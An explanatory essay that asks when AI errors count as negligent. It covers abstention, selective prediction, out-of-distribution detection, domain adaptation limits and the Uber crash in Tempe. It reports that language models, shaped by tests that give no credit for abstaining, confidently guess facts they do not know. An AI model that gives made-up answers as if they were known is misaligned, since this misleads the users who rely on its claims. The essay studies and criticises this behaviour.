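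Limits in the model class, the data or the computation don't excuse an assistant that invents a birthday, because it could have abstained under the same limits. Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never make one. Calibration in their sense comes from imitating the training data well, and the maker of an assistant is free to train it for something else.

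When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame such guessing on the tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose that each test state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right loses 1 point on average, and a random guess at a birthday loses almost 9.

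A developer who trains for the usual tests is following industry custom, which is relevant to negligence but doesn't settle it. The downside of abstaining was a serious objection for chest X-rays, but it is tiny here, because a date with one chance in 365 of being right is almost useless to the person who asked.

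## Systems that say "I don't know"

A system that can reply "I don't know", as an assistant can when asked for an unfamiliar birthday, may be able to avoid an error even when it could not have given the right answer. Whether the error was reasonable then depends on whether the system had grounds to be sure and how burdensome it would have been to ask. Learning theory has a strict standard, under which a learner may answer only when the evidence determines the answer, and a looser one, which allows errors at a chosen rate.

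### Answering only when the evidence settles it

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out the strict standard, called KWIK learning. The learner is given the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. An opponent picks the true rule from H and then presents inputs one at a time, in any order it chooses. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is more than ε from the truth, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. After each "I don't know", the learner sees the right answer, sometimes with noise added. The number of these replies must stay below a limit fixed in advance, because otherwise a learner could pass by never answering.

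The enumeration algorithm meets this standard if H is finite and the answers contain no noise. It keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer for a new input, it gives that answer. If any two disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that predicted wrongly. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm can give that reply at most |H| − 1 times.

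In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar owner wants to predict which groups of regulars will fight. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who they are. Ten regulars can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, so an owner who memorised what each group did might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so an owner who used enumeration would have to say it at most 89 times.

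Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl come in on the first night. They will fight if the instigator is one of them and the peacemaker is one of the other seven, which is true in 3 × 7 = 21 hypotheses. The other 69 predict peace, so the owner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, and 21 hypotheses remain. All of them put the instigator among Ann, Bob and Carl, so the owner can now predict peace for any group drawn from the other seven, including groups that have never met. If Ann and Dave come in the next night, 6 of the 21 hypotheses predict a fight and 15 predict peace. An owner who predicts peace because most hypotheses do may well be right. But if a fight breaks out, the error was avoidable by the KWIK standard, because the evidence had not ruled out a fight.

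A learner that doesn't check what its evidence leaves open may never find out that it is wrong. Li and colleagues show this with a traveller who repeatedly chooses among three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The traveller doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. All three routes include four stretches with features (1, 1, 1), which cost 3 each. The top route adds two stretches with features (0, 0, 1), the middle route adds one with (1, 0, 0), and the bottom route adds one with (0, 1, 1) and one with (0, 0, 0). The total costs are 12, 13 and 14, respectively.

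The traveller starts with the middle route because it has the fewest stretches, and observes costs of 3 and 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations perfectly, so ordinary regression, which looks for weights that fit the data, can easily produce them. With those weights, the estimated costs are 14 for the top route, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom, so the traveller takes the middle route forever, and every trip costs exactly what the model predicted.

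A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from what it has seen. Since (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), that stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the bottom route must cost 14. No combination of the observed stretches gives (0, 0, 1), so its cost is unknown. The learner provisionally assumes that it is zero, tries the top route on the second trip and discovers the cheapest way. With d features, such a learner takes a wrong route at most d times. (Assuming the best about unknown options is harmless on roads. With drugs, the learner should ask someone first.)

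Every prediction in the first traveller's log would be correct. If a system chooses which cases it encounters, a good record on them is therefore weak evidence of care.

### What certainty costs

Learning even a simple rule without making mistakes can require saying "I don't know" a great many times. One such rule is a conjunction, which holds only if all of a set of conditions are met. For example, a grant might go only to applicants who meet every criterion in an unknown subset of n criteria. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes before it learns the rule. Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 40 criteria, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may say "I don't know" roughly a million times.

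Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, illustrate the problem with an even simpler class, in which exactly one input is positive. Suppose exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible combinations of 20 drugs is dangerous. A learner that calls every combination safe makes one mistake and then knows the answer. A KWIK learner can't rule out any combination it hasn't seen, so it may have to abstain 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 times. If each abstention requires a pharmacist call costing 5, avoiding that one poisoning could cost over 5 million. By Hand's formula, this is worth paying only if the expected loss from the poisoning is larger.

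Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow the learner a small number of mistakes. When one mistake is allowed, the learner counts the surviving hypotheses on each side. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, the learner goes with the majority, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before the mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| of these abstentions. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, which the learner can sort out by enumeration. The total is at most 2√|H| abstentions, and a refined version needs about √(2|H|). The same calculation solves the puzzle of using two eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

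Permitting one mistake cuts the bar owner's limit from 89 abstentions to about 13. With a million hypotheses, it cuts the limit from 999,999 to about 1,414, and permitting a second mistake cuts it to 300. An owner who always follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses never abstains and makes at most six mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those left from the original 90. Permitting one mistake also changes the verdict on the second night. Six hypotheses are fewer than √90 ≈ 9.5, so an owner who can still make one mistake should predict peace for Ann and Dave. KWIK counts an error there as a fault, but this allowance permits it.

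Allowing a system some mistakes is easier to accept if they are all of the less harmful kind, as they are with one of Sayedi and colleagues' algorithms. Suppose a company buys food from 20 suppliers, a batch is contaminated if it contains anything from a bad supplier, and a laboratory later tests every batch. The algorithm calls a batch clean only if it has already cleared every supplier involved. If exactly one supplier is in doubt, it abstains, and if two or more are in doubt, it calls the batch contaminated. It makes at most 10 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 20 − 2M times. Every mistake is a false alarm, so the company throws away some good food but never sells a bad batch as clean.

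### When the truth is not in the class

These guarantees assume that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Suppose the bar has two instigators, Ann and Dave. After the fight between Ann, Bob and Carl, enumeration wrongly predicts peace for Dave and Eve instead of abstaining. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the learner sees the right answer only when it abstains, so it could repeat this error indefinitely. If it ever eliminates its last hypothesis, that will show the class was wrong, but it may happen too late.

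This complicates a test of fault because the maker chooses the class of hypotheses. A smaller class produces fewer disagreements, so a maker can reduce abstentions by assuming more. The lower abstention rate looks like knowledge but may only reflect a narrow set of hypotheses.

Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK to cases where the truth lies outside the class of models. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the definition to allow for errors that come from the class itself. An efficient learner under the relaxed definition still yields an efficient method of learning by trial and error, but they find that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems. No realistic class of models contains the exact truth about chest X-rays, so the relaxed definition is the relevant one for a hospital,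 and learning there may be slower.

If patients with identical X-rays have different conditions, no learner can be sure of the diagnosis, so a KWIK learner has to state a probability instead. Li and colleagues show that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) abstentions are enough to estimate one probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For patients with a faint shadow, estimating the chance of cancer to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 patients, whom somebody else must diagnose. After that, a learner that correctly puts the chance at 5% makes no error when one patient in 20 turns out to have cancer. A learner that stops abstaining too early and states an inaccurate probability does make an error.

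### Choosing how often to be wrong

Selective prediction, the looser standard, has the system answer only when its confidence is high enough. Two numbers describe the result: coverage (the share of cases it answers) and the error rate on those cases. Raising the required confidence usually lowers both.

To choose the required confidence, one needs a price for abstaining. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, charge 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. If the likeliest answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the system should abstain when

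p < 1 − c.

Chow's rule, from work published in 1957 and 1970, sets how confident a system should be before it answers rather than abstains. If a wrong answer is as bad as five abstentions, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

When losses are unequal, the same reasoning involves comparing three losses. Of the earlier 1,000 patients, 800 have clear X-rays, 160 have faint shadows and 40 have distinct masses. In this example, a miss again counts as 99 false alarms, and passing a patient to a radiologist counts as half a false alarm, including the losses from the radiologist's own mistakes.

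| Policy | Coverage | Error on answered cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all, flag only masses | 100% | 2.2% | 1,198 |
| Answer all, flag shadows and masses | 100% | 16.6% | 558 |
| Pass on the shadows | 84% | 1.7% | 486 |
| Pass on the shadows and masses | 80% | 0.5% | 496 |
| Pass on everyone | 0% | none | 500 |

The policy with the lowest total burden has more than three times the error rate of the one below it. Flagging all 40 masses causes 10 false alarms, while having a radiologist read them is as burdensome as 20 false alarms. A maker who advertises a very low error rate on answered cases may be sending too much work to someone else.

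The verdict on the clear X-rays is much less secure. Clearing such a patient carries an average loss of 99 × 0.005 = 0.495, just under the 0.5 for referring them to a radiologist. If the loss from referral were 0.49, the model should refer all 800, and the four missed cancers would be avoidable errors rather than reasonable ones. The loss from each referral can also rise with the number of referrals, because a department that can read 200 images a day can't read 1,000 with the same care.

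Cortes and colleagues drop KWIK's assumption that a learner is shown the correct answer after it abstains. A hospital's model doesn't get that answer unless someone sends the radiologist's diagnosis back to the model's developer. The paper also drops the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct. One of its algorithms chooses among K policies, each with its own way of answering and of deciding when to abstain. Over T cases, the algorithm's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single policy by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K), where c is the loss for abstaining. With 100 policies, 10,000 cases and c = 0.2, the excess is at most about 310, or 0.03 per case. This standard compares the learner with the best available policy rather than with one that is always right, which is closer to how a court treats a person.

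### Setting the threshold

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, but models produce scores that may not match them. If a model gives some patients a 0.3% chance of cancer and 2% of them have it, the model will clear people it should have referred for review. Calibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, would correct this, but for rare diseases it requires data from a great many patients. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 patients will usually contain two to nine cancers, so the estimated rate is far too imprecise when the threshold for clearing someone is also about 0.5%.

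Scores can also match outcomes on average but be badly wrong for a recognisable group. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a score of 0.4%, and four have cancer, as predicted. If all four are among the 100 smokers, the smokers' rate is 4% and everyone else's is zero. A maker who checked only the average would let the model clear every smoker.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold without assuming that the model's scores are accurate. Suppose the maker keeps 99 diagnosed patients out of the training data. For each patient, the maker records a number for how poorly the model rated the true diagnosis, such as one minus the probability the model gave it, and sorts the 99 numbers from best to worst. For a new patient, the model calculates the same number for every possible diagnosis and lists those whose number is no worse than the 95th. If the new patient comes from the same population, the number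 for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, so the list includes that diagnosis at least 95% of the time. The model answers if the list contains exactly one diagnosis and otherwise abstains.

The 95% is an average over all patients, including those on whom the model abstains. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a list with both "normal" and "abnormal", which can't be wrong, and the other 500 get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 50 of them. The model's output includes the correct diagnosis for 95% of all patients, but 10% of its single diagnoses are wrong. The problem is worse for rare diseases. Only 4.2% of the patients in the table have cancer, so a model that lists only "normal" for everybody would meet the 95% target and miss every cancer. A maker with data on enough sick patients can deal with this by using them alone to set a separate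 threshold. Neither calibration nor conformal prediction offers much protection once the new patients differ from the old ones.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often language models guess at facts that they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as

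wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October rates as 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's November models guessed more, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

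The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Combining its figures gives approximate results per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
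| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable guesses slightly more often than Opus when it doesn't know, yet a smaller share of its answers is wrong, because it knows more. Compared with Argon, Fable gets 31 more questions right and about 10 more wrong. Argon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. With the 9-point deduction that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence target of 90%, Argon would score about 30 and Fable about −30. (A model trained for that deduction would presumably guess less.)

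Developers can largely control how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that, in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google then cut its hallucination rate by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users also have some control, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a rate of 8%.

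The incentives have also improved a little. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's overall index and avoiding guesses a 5% weight. If Argon guessed at every question it now leaves unanswered and got a quarter of them right, it would gain about 1.3 index points for accuracy and lose about 4.8 for guessing.

Developers can build the same trade-off into training by including Kalai and colleagues' deduction in the reward. With a confidence target of t, an answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t, as in Chow's rule. The penalty works only if the model has some internal signal of which answers are unreliable, and if the training includes questions it can't answer. If it can answer every training question correctly, abstaining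 never increases its reward.

A model may also learn to abstain in one kind of task but not in another. *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026) reports that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, lists missing information and checks back with the user when a request is vague. Yet on Artificial Analysis's factual questions, Carbon's rate of guessing was nearly three times Argon's. The two findings are compatible because noticing an ambiguous request is different from noticing that a remembered fact is unreliable.

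### Which standard is fair

KWIK is too strict as a general test of fault. It makes almost every wrong answer a fault, since the learner could have asked, even if asking would have caused far more trouble than the error. It is reasonable when abstaining causes little trouble and the possible answers are well understood, such as when an assistant looks up a date in a database.

Selective prediction has the opposite weakness if the maker treats the chosen error rate as permission to make avoidable errors. Suppose a model may be wrong on up to 2% of the 10,000 cases it answers, and it makes 150 errors, which is within its limit of 200. Perhaps 100 of those errors came from cases in which its confidence was only 55%, and a radiologist would have settled each of them for a small fee. The overall error rate would not show that these errors were avoidable.

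Chow's rule avoids this because it applies to each case. An error is reasonable if, given the probabilities a careful maker would have had, abstaining on cases like this one would have done more harm than good. The overall error rate follows from the rule, so nobody has to allow a rate in advance. KWIK still provides useful evidence. If the hypotheses that fitted the data gave different predictions for a patient, the maker can't claim that the data determined the answer and has to show that asking would have been too burdensome.

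The error on the smoker's clear X-ray passes this test only because the cost of a radiologist is set at 0.5, and it would fail if the cost were 0.49. Someone has to set that cost, and a hospital that sets it alone has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the radiologist while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed diagnosis.

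## When mistakes on unfamiliar inputs count as unforeseeable

An AI system decides whether to answer or abstain using probabilities learned from past cases, and these can be badly wrong for a case unlike any of them. When the system errs on an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that its training data did not represent, its maker may argue that nobody could have expected better. That argument excuses a confident answer only if the system could neither have inferred the right answer nor have detected that the input was unfamiliar.

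Suppose a model trained only on adults' chest X-rays receives a baby's. Babies have a large thymus, a gland that shrinks with age and can look like a mass on an X-ray. Nothing in the training data shows that this shadow is normal, so the model could not have inferred the right answer. But a baby's X-ray is easy to recognise, if only from the date of birth, so the model should have passed it to a doctor, and a confident wrong answer is not excusable. If a new virus causes a pneumonia that looks exactly like a familiar one, a model that confidently reports the familiar kind makes an excusable error. It could not have inferred the right answer, and nothing indicated that the case was unusual.

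In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. One day a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three. More of the same training would not show which is right, but the vase is easy to notice because there has never been one there before.

### When old cases do not settle new ones

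Suppose a maker has diagnosed X-rays from hospital A and undiagnosed ones from hospital B, and wants a model that works at B. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make this possible:

- The two hospitals' images are similar.
- Some rule in the hypothesis class has a low error rate at both hospitals.
- Any given image carries the same probability of disease at both hospitals, and only the mix of images differs. This is called covariate shift.

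They proved that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the other two together do not guarantee success for any learning method that has no diagnoses from hospital B.

Learning can fail when no rule available to the model suits both hospitals. Suppose that at hospital A, all large nodules are spiky and cancerous, and all small ones are smooth and harmless. At hospital B, the large nodules are smooth and harmless, and the small ones are spiky and cancerous. Nodules with the same size and edge always have the same diagnosis, so covariate shift holds. The model can learn only rules based on size, and each size is as common at A as at B, so the images count as similar by the usual measure, which is roughly whether those rules can tell the two sets apart. The model learns from hospital A that large means cancer, so it is wrong about every patient at B. *A survey on domain adaptation theory*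 (2020) describes the general result that, under these conditions, the error rate can exceed one half with high probability.

In this example, the model could not have inferred the right answers, but anyone who looked at the edges would have noticed that hospital B's large nodules were unlike hospital A's. The model could not detect the change because its maker chose a class of rules that ignored edges, so this limitation is a weak excuse for the maker.

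A common remedy is to give extra weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this is unreliable too. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the data available to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves the results on one and ruins them on the other.

These theorems are a limited excuse, because they apply only to learners without diagnoses from the new hospital, and a maker can often buy some. With 400 randomly chosen diagnosed patients from hospital B, it can measure an error rate near 10% to within about three percentage points. In the example above, it would discover the severe failure after checking only a handful. Undiagnosed images, which are much cheaper, can also help. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows,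 even under very strong assumptions, but that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled.

### Predicting accuracy without new labels

A maker can sometimes estimate how much worse a model will do without any new diagnoses. John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that, for many models and kinds of shift, accuracy on the new data is close to a linear function of accuracy on the old data, after a suitable rescaling. Finding that line normally takes labels from the new source. But Baek and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that how often two neural networks agree tends to follow almost the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels.

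Ignoring the rescaling, suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of hospital A's images agree on 80% of hospital B's, and pairs that agree on 80% at A agree on 65% at B. Each one-point drop in agreement at A then corresponds to a 1.5-point drop at B. By the same relationship, a model with 88% accuracy at A should have about 77% at B.

The relationship does not always hold. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that it was weak for tissue slides from a new hospital and for some artificially corrupted photographs. No method of this kind can always work, because it would give the same estimate for two tasks that look identical without labels, even if the model does well on one and badly on the other. With the size-only rules, models that agreed with one another at hospital A would agree just as often at hospital B, so the method would estimate high accuracy at B even though every diagnosis there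 would be wrong.

An accuracy estimate based on agreement is useful mainly as a warning. A maker who sees a predicted drop from 88% to 77% and releases the model anyway can hardly call the extra errors unforeseeable. A reassuring estimate is weaker evidence that the maker took care, especially if the maker could have afforded 400 diagnoses to check it against.

### Why no detector catches every unfamiliar input

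A system that can't get unfamiliar inputs right might still be able to flag them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a system can learn to do this from familiar inputs alone. They proved that no method works for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources. One reason is that the sources can overlap. If the same image can come from either source, a detector will sometimes be wrong however it classifies that image. They also proved that detection can be impossible even when the sources never overlap.

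In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that the second problem can persist even if the learner can collect any number of familiar examples before it stops. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps. For example, training data with nodules of 5.1 mm and 5.3 mm do not settle whether a 5.2 mm nodule is familiar.

Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ, the learner can reject any input farther than τ from every training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri have similar results for sources whose probabilities vary smoothly across inputs.

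Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, but that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style. These theorems therefore don't excuse a model that diagnoses a collapsed lung in a photograph of a cat, though they might excuse one that mistakes a rare disease for a common one that looks nearly the same.

### What common detectors measure

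*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors in use have a more basic problem: they don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. These detectors rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Some measure how unsure the classifier is about which of those classes applies. Others measure how far the input's features, the classifier's internal summary of it, lie from those of the training data. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may be very confident that an aeroplane is a cat if the picture contains a feature that cats have and dogs lack.

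Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. Given one familiar picture and one of a dog, a detector based on distance rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time. The researchers also tested detectors based on uncertainty with 14 image models. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

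The obvious fixes help only partly. Training a network to have low confidence on a collection of strange pictures improved its detection of unfamiliar inputs on most tests, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class works if the maker correctly guesses which unfamiliar inputs will appear. One network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models do better, but on a hard test even the largest had an error above 5% that no detector using its features could remove.

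Plaut reports a similar problem with a game-playing agent. The agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Using several established detectors, including one that compares a group of models, to decide when to ask for help worked no better than choosing levels at random. Moving a small coin is a much subtler change than researchers usually test.

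A log showing that a model's detector raised no alarm is poor evidence that nobody could have noticed the input was unfamiliar. The detector may have measured something other than unfamiliarity, and a simpler check might have worked. The baby's date of birth was in the hospital's records, and comparing it with the ages in the training data would have taken almost no effort.

### Mixing ordinary and arbitrary inputs

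A system doesn't need to detect an unfamiliar input if it can answer it correctly. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, built this into a model of learning. In each round, either nature draws an ordinary input from a fixed distribution, or an opponent injects any input it likes. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the right answer, but it never finds out which inputs were injected. Its total error is

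wrong answers on all inputs + abstentions on ordinary inputs.

A learner is not penalized for abstaining on an injected input, so the opponent cannot raise the learner's penalty just by injecting more of them. KWIK learning, by contrast, counts every abstention against the learner.

Suppose a nodule is dangerous if its diameter exceeds an unknown cutoff. An opponent who chooses every nodule can always pick one between the largest known harmless nodule and the smallest known dangerous one. A learner that has to answer may be wrong every time, and one that abstains inside this gap may have to abstain forever. But ordinary nodules rarely fall in the gap. Among n + 1 ordinary nodules in random order, at most two are closest to the cutoff, one on each side, so the chance that the last nodule falls in the gap left by the others is at most 2/(n + 1). Over a million ordinary nodules, this adds up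 to about 28 needless abstentions and no mistakes. Nodules added by an opponent don't raise this bound, because they can only narrow the gap.

Most classes are harder than this. The standard measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs its rules can label in every possible way. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label any one nodule harmless or dangerous, but they can't label a small one dangerous and a larger one harmless.

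Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, settled how well a learner can do in several versions of this problem. If it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can compute a number that measures how much the remaining rules could still disagree about such inputs. For each new input, it works out what this number would become if the answer were yes and if it were no. If both results are more than three quarters of the current number, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger result, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of the remaining disagreement. The number starts no higher than (1 + β)^d, where β is a setting that the designer chooses, and never falls below 1. Over T rounds, this gives

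mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3), and expected needless abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions, even if most of the million inputs are injected. With β = 10,000, the limits are about 320 mistakes and 200 needless abstentions.

No maker could be expected to achieve this, because it requires knowing the distribution, which is a very strong condition here. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that naively estimating the quantities used in Goel and colleagues' original method from data would take a number of samples that grows as T raised to some multiple of d. Even if that multiple is one, the example would need 10⁶⁰ samples.

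### When nobody knows what is ordinary

Blanchard and colleagues prove that a learner that does not know the distribution can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its needless abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1, if the opponent fixes the injections in advance. For d = 10 and a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, this gives the following choices.

| α | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
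|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

For each α and d, there is also a class on which no learner can do substantially better on both counts. The best balance gives a total of order √(dT), or about 3,200 here. Nine months earlier, the best general guarantee was of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000, ignoring factors that depend on d (Yu and Blanchard, 2026, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*).

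Edelman and Goel's proof shows where the unavoidable errors come from. It uses a tree in which every branching point has 1,000 branches and a hidden route runs from the root to the top. Each input is a branch, and the learner must either say whether it lies on the route or abstain. The million inputs come in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block contains random branches from one branching point on the route, so each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right branch. One block, chosen at random, consists of ordinary inputs and the other 999 of injections, but the data doesn't reveal which is which. A learner that answers "no" until it finds the right branch makes a mistake in about 63% of the blocks, or 632 in all. A learner that always abstains makes no mistakes, but its 1,000 abstentions in the ordinary block are needless. No strategy does much better than these two.

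Some errors on unfamiliar inputs are therefore unavoidable even for a learner that can abstain on any input. But the tree was designed to be hard, and other classes, such as the cutoff rules, are easy to learn without knowing the distribution. A maker that relies on this result would have to show that its problem resembles the tree.

The guarantees weaken if the opponent can react to the learner's behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues' results for this case cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. Even there, the bound on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵ (ln T)⁵ for p input features and T inputs. With ten features and a million inputs, that term is about 50 billion, far more than the number of inputs, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale.

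All these results also assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the true rule, as in KWIK learning. Here the rule also covers injected inputs, so the opponent can choose strange inputs but can't change their correct labels. The theory therefore excludes mistaken labels. It also excludes the new virus, the clearest case of an excusable error, because the same image would then have two right answers.

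*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the opponent choose the labels too. The learner's mistakes are then compared with those of the best single rule in the class. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, the learner can keep its extra mistakes and its needless abstentions each to the order of T^(2/3), apart from factors that depend on the class and log T. Ignoring those factors, that is about 10,000 of each for a million inputs. But if the best rule is wrong 100,000 times, the guarantee allows roughly 110,000 mistakes. Montasser also proves a version with a stricter comparison, which counts the best rule's mistakes only on inputs the learner chose to answer.

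### The Uber crash in Tempe

Not penalising a system for abstaining on unfamiliar inputs assumes that somebody is ready to take over. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her. It was designed not to use emergency braking merely to make a crash less severe, and relied instead on the human operator, who was streaming a television show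 on her phone.

Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports the NTSB's finding that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. That finding doesn't make the crash unforeseeable for the system, and a pedestrian in the middle of the road was not outside everything its design provided for.

The system may not have been able to identify the object as a pedestrian, but it didn't need to, because slowing down would have been right for anything moving towards the car's lane, whether a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. At 45 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about three seconds, little more than half the time available. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber wrote that software after the crash, so it doesn't show that the old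 version was carelessly designed, but it does suggest that the sensors had gathered enough information.

The unfamiliarity was also noticeable. A classification that keeps changing is a sign that something doesn't fit, and "unknown object" is about as explicit as such a sign can be. The system could register its uncertainty but had no suitable response to it. Abstaining by handing over to the operator 1.2 seconds before impact was hardly useful, even with an attentive operator.

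Uber could reply that this was a system under development, that everyone expected it to fail sometimes, and that the operator was the precaution. The NTSB partly agrees. It names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that Uber had done too little to keep operators attentive, had recently removed the second operator from its cars, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. It concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, among them its inability to handle a pedestrian crossing away from an intersection. (The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.)

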